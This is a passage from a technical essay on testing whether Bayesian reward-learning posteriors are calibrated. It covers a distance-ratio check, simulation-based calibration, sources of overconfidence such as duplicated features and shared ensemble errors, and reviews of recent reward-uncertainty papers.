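**Theorem.** If the true reward is drawn from the prior, the data follow the likelihood that the learner assumes, and the learner computes the exact posterior, then the distance ratio is 1.

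**Proof.** The joint probability of the true reward and the data is p(R\*) p(data | R\*), which equals p(data) p(R\* | data). Given the data, R\* therefore has the same distribution as a posterior draw and is independent of R. Replacing R' by R\* leaves the average distance unchanged. ∎

A ratio well above 1 means the truth tends to be further from the draws than the draws are from each other. Assuming too high a rationality can cause this when data are scarce, though it does no harm with unlimited data. Suppose D has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a person with α = 1 answers one question. The distance between two reward functions is 1 if they disagree about which action is better, and 0 otherwise.

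| α that the learner assumes | Stated probability that the chosen action is better | Actual probability | Truth to draw | Draw to draw | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 3.3 |

The check detects overconfidence but is barely sensitive to underconfidence. A learner that ignored the data and always returned the prior would get a ratio of exactly 1. The designer should therefore also report how far the spread has fallen from its value under the prior.

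For squared distances with L2 norms, the ratio needs no pairs. If z\* is the standardized true reward and m is the average standardized draw, it equals

(1 − E[z\*·m]) / (1 − E[‖m‖²])

provided no canonical reward is zero.

### Running the check in simulation

The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a reward function from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Simulate a person's answers under this reward, with as many questions as the real study will ask.
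3. Run the complete learning method on the answers and take draws from its posterior.
4. Compute the distances from the truth to the draws and between the draws, in the environment where the agent will act.

After many repetitions, the ratio is the average of the first kind of distance divided by the average of the second. Dividing within each repetition is less stable, because some posteriors will have a spread close to zero. Noise in the estimated distances pulls the ratio towards 1, so an environment small enough for exact calculation is best.

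This is related to simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues introduced in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). For each simulated data set, they take one number, such as a parameter, and count how many posterior draws fall below its true value. If the method is correct, this rank is equally likely to be anything from zero to the number of draws. If the posterior is too narrow, the ranks cluster near zero and the maximum. For scale, *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) uses 1,000 simulated data sets with 500 posterior draws each.

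That paper computes ranks for each parameter separately. In reward learning, this would miss the same faults as checking the coverage of r1 and r2. Ranking D, or the difference in return between two policies, avoids this. Another option is to rank the true reward and the posterior draws by their average distance to all the others. If the method is correct, the true reward is equally likely to have any rank.

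The simulation cannot detect an error that the simulator and the learner share. Talts and colleagues stress that their method tests only the computation. If the real person habitually favours the first option, but the simulated person and the learner's model both omit this habit, the ratio will be 1 even though the system is wrong about the real person.

One remedy is to simulate people who differ from the learner's model. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) uses ranks in this way to test how well different statistical models perform on data that violate their assumptions. Suppose the designer simulates the person who favours the first option, with 500 answers and a prior standard deviation of 10 for D. The better action then differs between the truth and a draw about 8% of the time, but between two draws only about 0.4% of the time, so the ratio is about 20. This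 method reveals only the faults the designer thinks of simulating.

To test the model of the human itself, Talts and colleagues recommend checking its predictions against real data. For the person above, the learner predicts that she will pick action 1 in 73% of her choices, and she does. The prediction fails only if the designer reorders the options, because she then picks action 1 5% of the time. Predictions about the same kind of question can be perfect even though the learned reward is wrong, so varying the questions is important.

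A designer could also draw reward functions from the prior and pay real participants according to them. She would then know the true reward without simulating the person, although people may pursue an assigned reward differently from their own goals.

### Other sources of false narrowness

Copied features can tilt a prior towards some classes, as the flat prior over r1 and r2 did. Suppose 19 of a reward function's 20 features are copies of the same measure of speed, and the other measures safety. If all the weights are independent with the same Gaussian prior, the total weight on speed has a standard deviation √19 times that of the weight on safety. The prior therefore gives an 86% probability that speed matters more. The distance ratio doesn't detect this if the simulated truths come from the same prior, so the designer should also draw some truths from a different prior.

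How answers are recorded can make a person look more rational than they are. Hahami and colleagues warn that the usual training loss turns preferences of 51% and 99% into the same label, which degrades calibration. Whether this happens depends on how the labels arise. If each label is one person's answer, a 51% preference will produce opposing labels 49% of the time, and the model can still learn the 51%. But if the designer records only the majority's choice, the labels will all agree and a nearly even split will look like certainty.

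Ensemble members that share training data or a pretrained network also share errors, which don't show up as disagreement. Suppose the members' estimates of D have a common error with standard deviation s, and each has an independent error with standard deviation v. Two members then differ by 2v² in mean square, and a member differs from the truth by s² + v². The ratio of these is

(s² + v²) / (2v²)

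It is 1 if s = v, but 6.1 if s = 1 and v = 0.3. Adding more members only gives a more precise estimate of v.

One ensemble in *RewardUQ* consists of 20 small output networks that share one frozen language model. To keep the networks diverse, the training loss penalizes them for moving away from their random starting weights. The spread of their predictions therefore depends partly on the strength of this penalty, which the researchers chose by trying several values.

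### Tests of learned posteriors

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of a reward posterior's calibration. They generated 100 random 8 × 8 grids with Gaussian rewards for each state, and simulated five demonstrations of five steps in each grid. They compared three methods. ValueWalk, the reference, samples from the posterior with a Markov chain. QVIRL, their own method, fits a Gaussian distribution to the optimal action values. AVRIL is an earlier approximation. The table shows how often each method's 90% credible intervals contained the truth, and the return of a policy trained on the average reward, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100.

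| Method | Coverage of state rewards | Coverage of action probabilities | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.888 | 0.910 | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 0.901 | 0.913 | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 0.521 | 0.727 | −22.2 |

AVRIL is overconfident. Bajgar and colleagues explain that it ties the rewards to a single estimate of the action values, which leaves out uncertainty about the optimal policy. When the system chose which demonstrations to request, AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests.

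Coverage of state rewards is a lenient test here. The demonstrations visit at most 25 of the 64 states, and a posterior that stays close to the prior is automatically calibrated in the others. A method whose intervals covered only 70% of the rewards in 25 visited states could still score 0.82 overall. The action probabilities are more informative, because shaping doesn't affect them. QVIRL passes both tests, but the simulated demonstrators followed the same Boltzmann model that the learners assume, so the results don't show how well it works when that model describes people incorrectly.

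Studies of larger reward models mostly test predicted answers instead of rewards. They often use the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by their predicted probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency. In *RewardUQ*, this error was typically below 0.10 and the corresponding error for the bounds below 0.04. However, the researchers selected the settings partly for good calibration on validation data. They also set the bounds two standard deviations from the mean for the ensemble of output networks but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian last layer, so equal standard deviations don't mean equal uncertainty across methods. For the ensemble, the error of the bounds rose sharply with a general-purpose language model of 32 billion parameters. Zhou and Biyik found the lowest calibration error for their own method and one of the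 four alternatives. The example of the person who favours the first option shows that a model can predict answers well and still have the wrong reward.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) tests models that score the individual steps of a solution. It trains an ensemble on 80% of a data set and a second network on the remaining 20% to turn the ensemble's scores into a belief about each step. The labels come from 16 attempts to complete each solution. The method's average Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, was 0.1231, compared with 0.1668 for a rival method. Three standard ways of recalibrating a single model on the same held-out data did worse than both methods on most measures. Here the labels fix the zero and the scale of the scores, so it makes sense to calibrate each score separately.

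The coverage guarantee in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* also relies on held-out data. The method widens its intervals until they cover the required share of known rewards in a calibration set. The guarantee holds on average for new answers that are exchangeable with the calibration answers, meaning that their combined order carries no information. Training a chatbot on the reward model changes the answers it gives, so the guarantee may fail after training.
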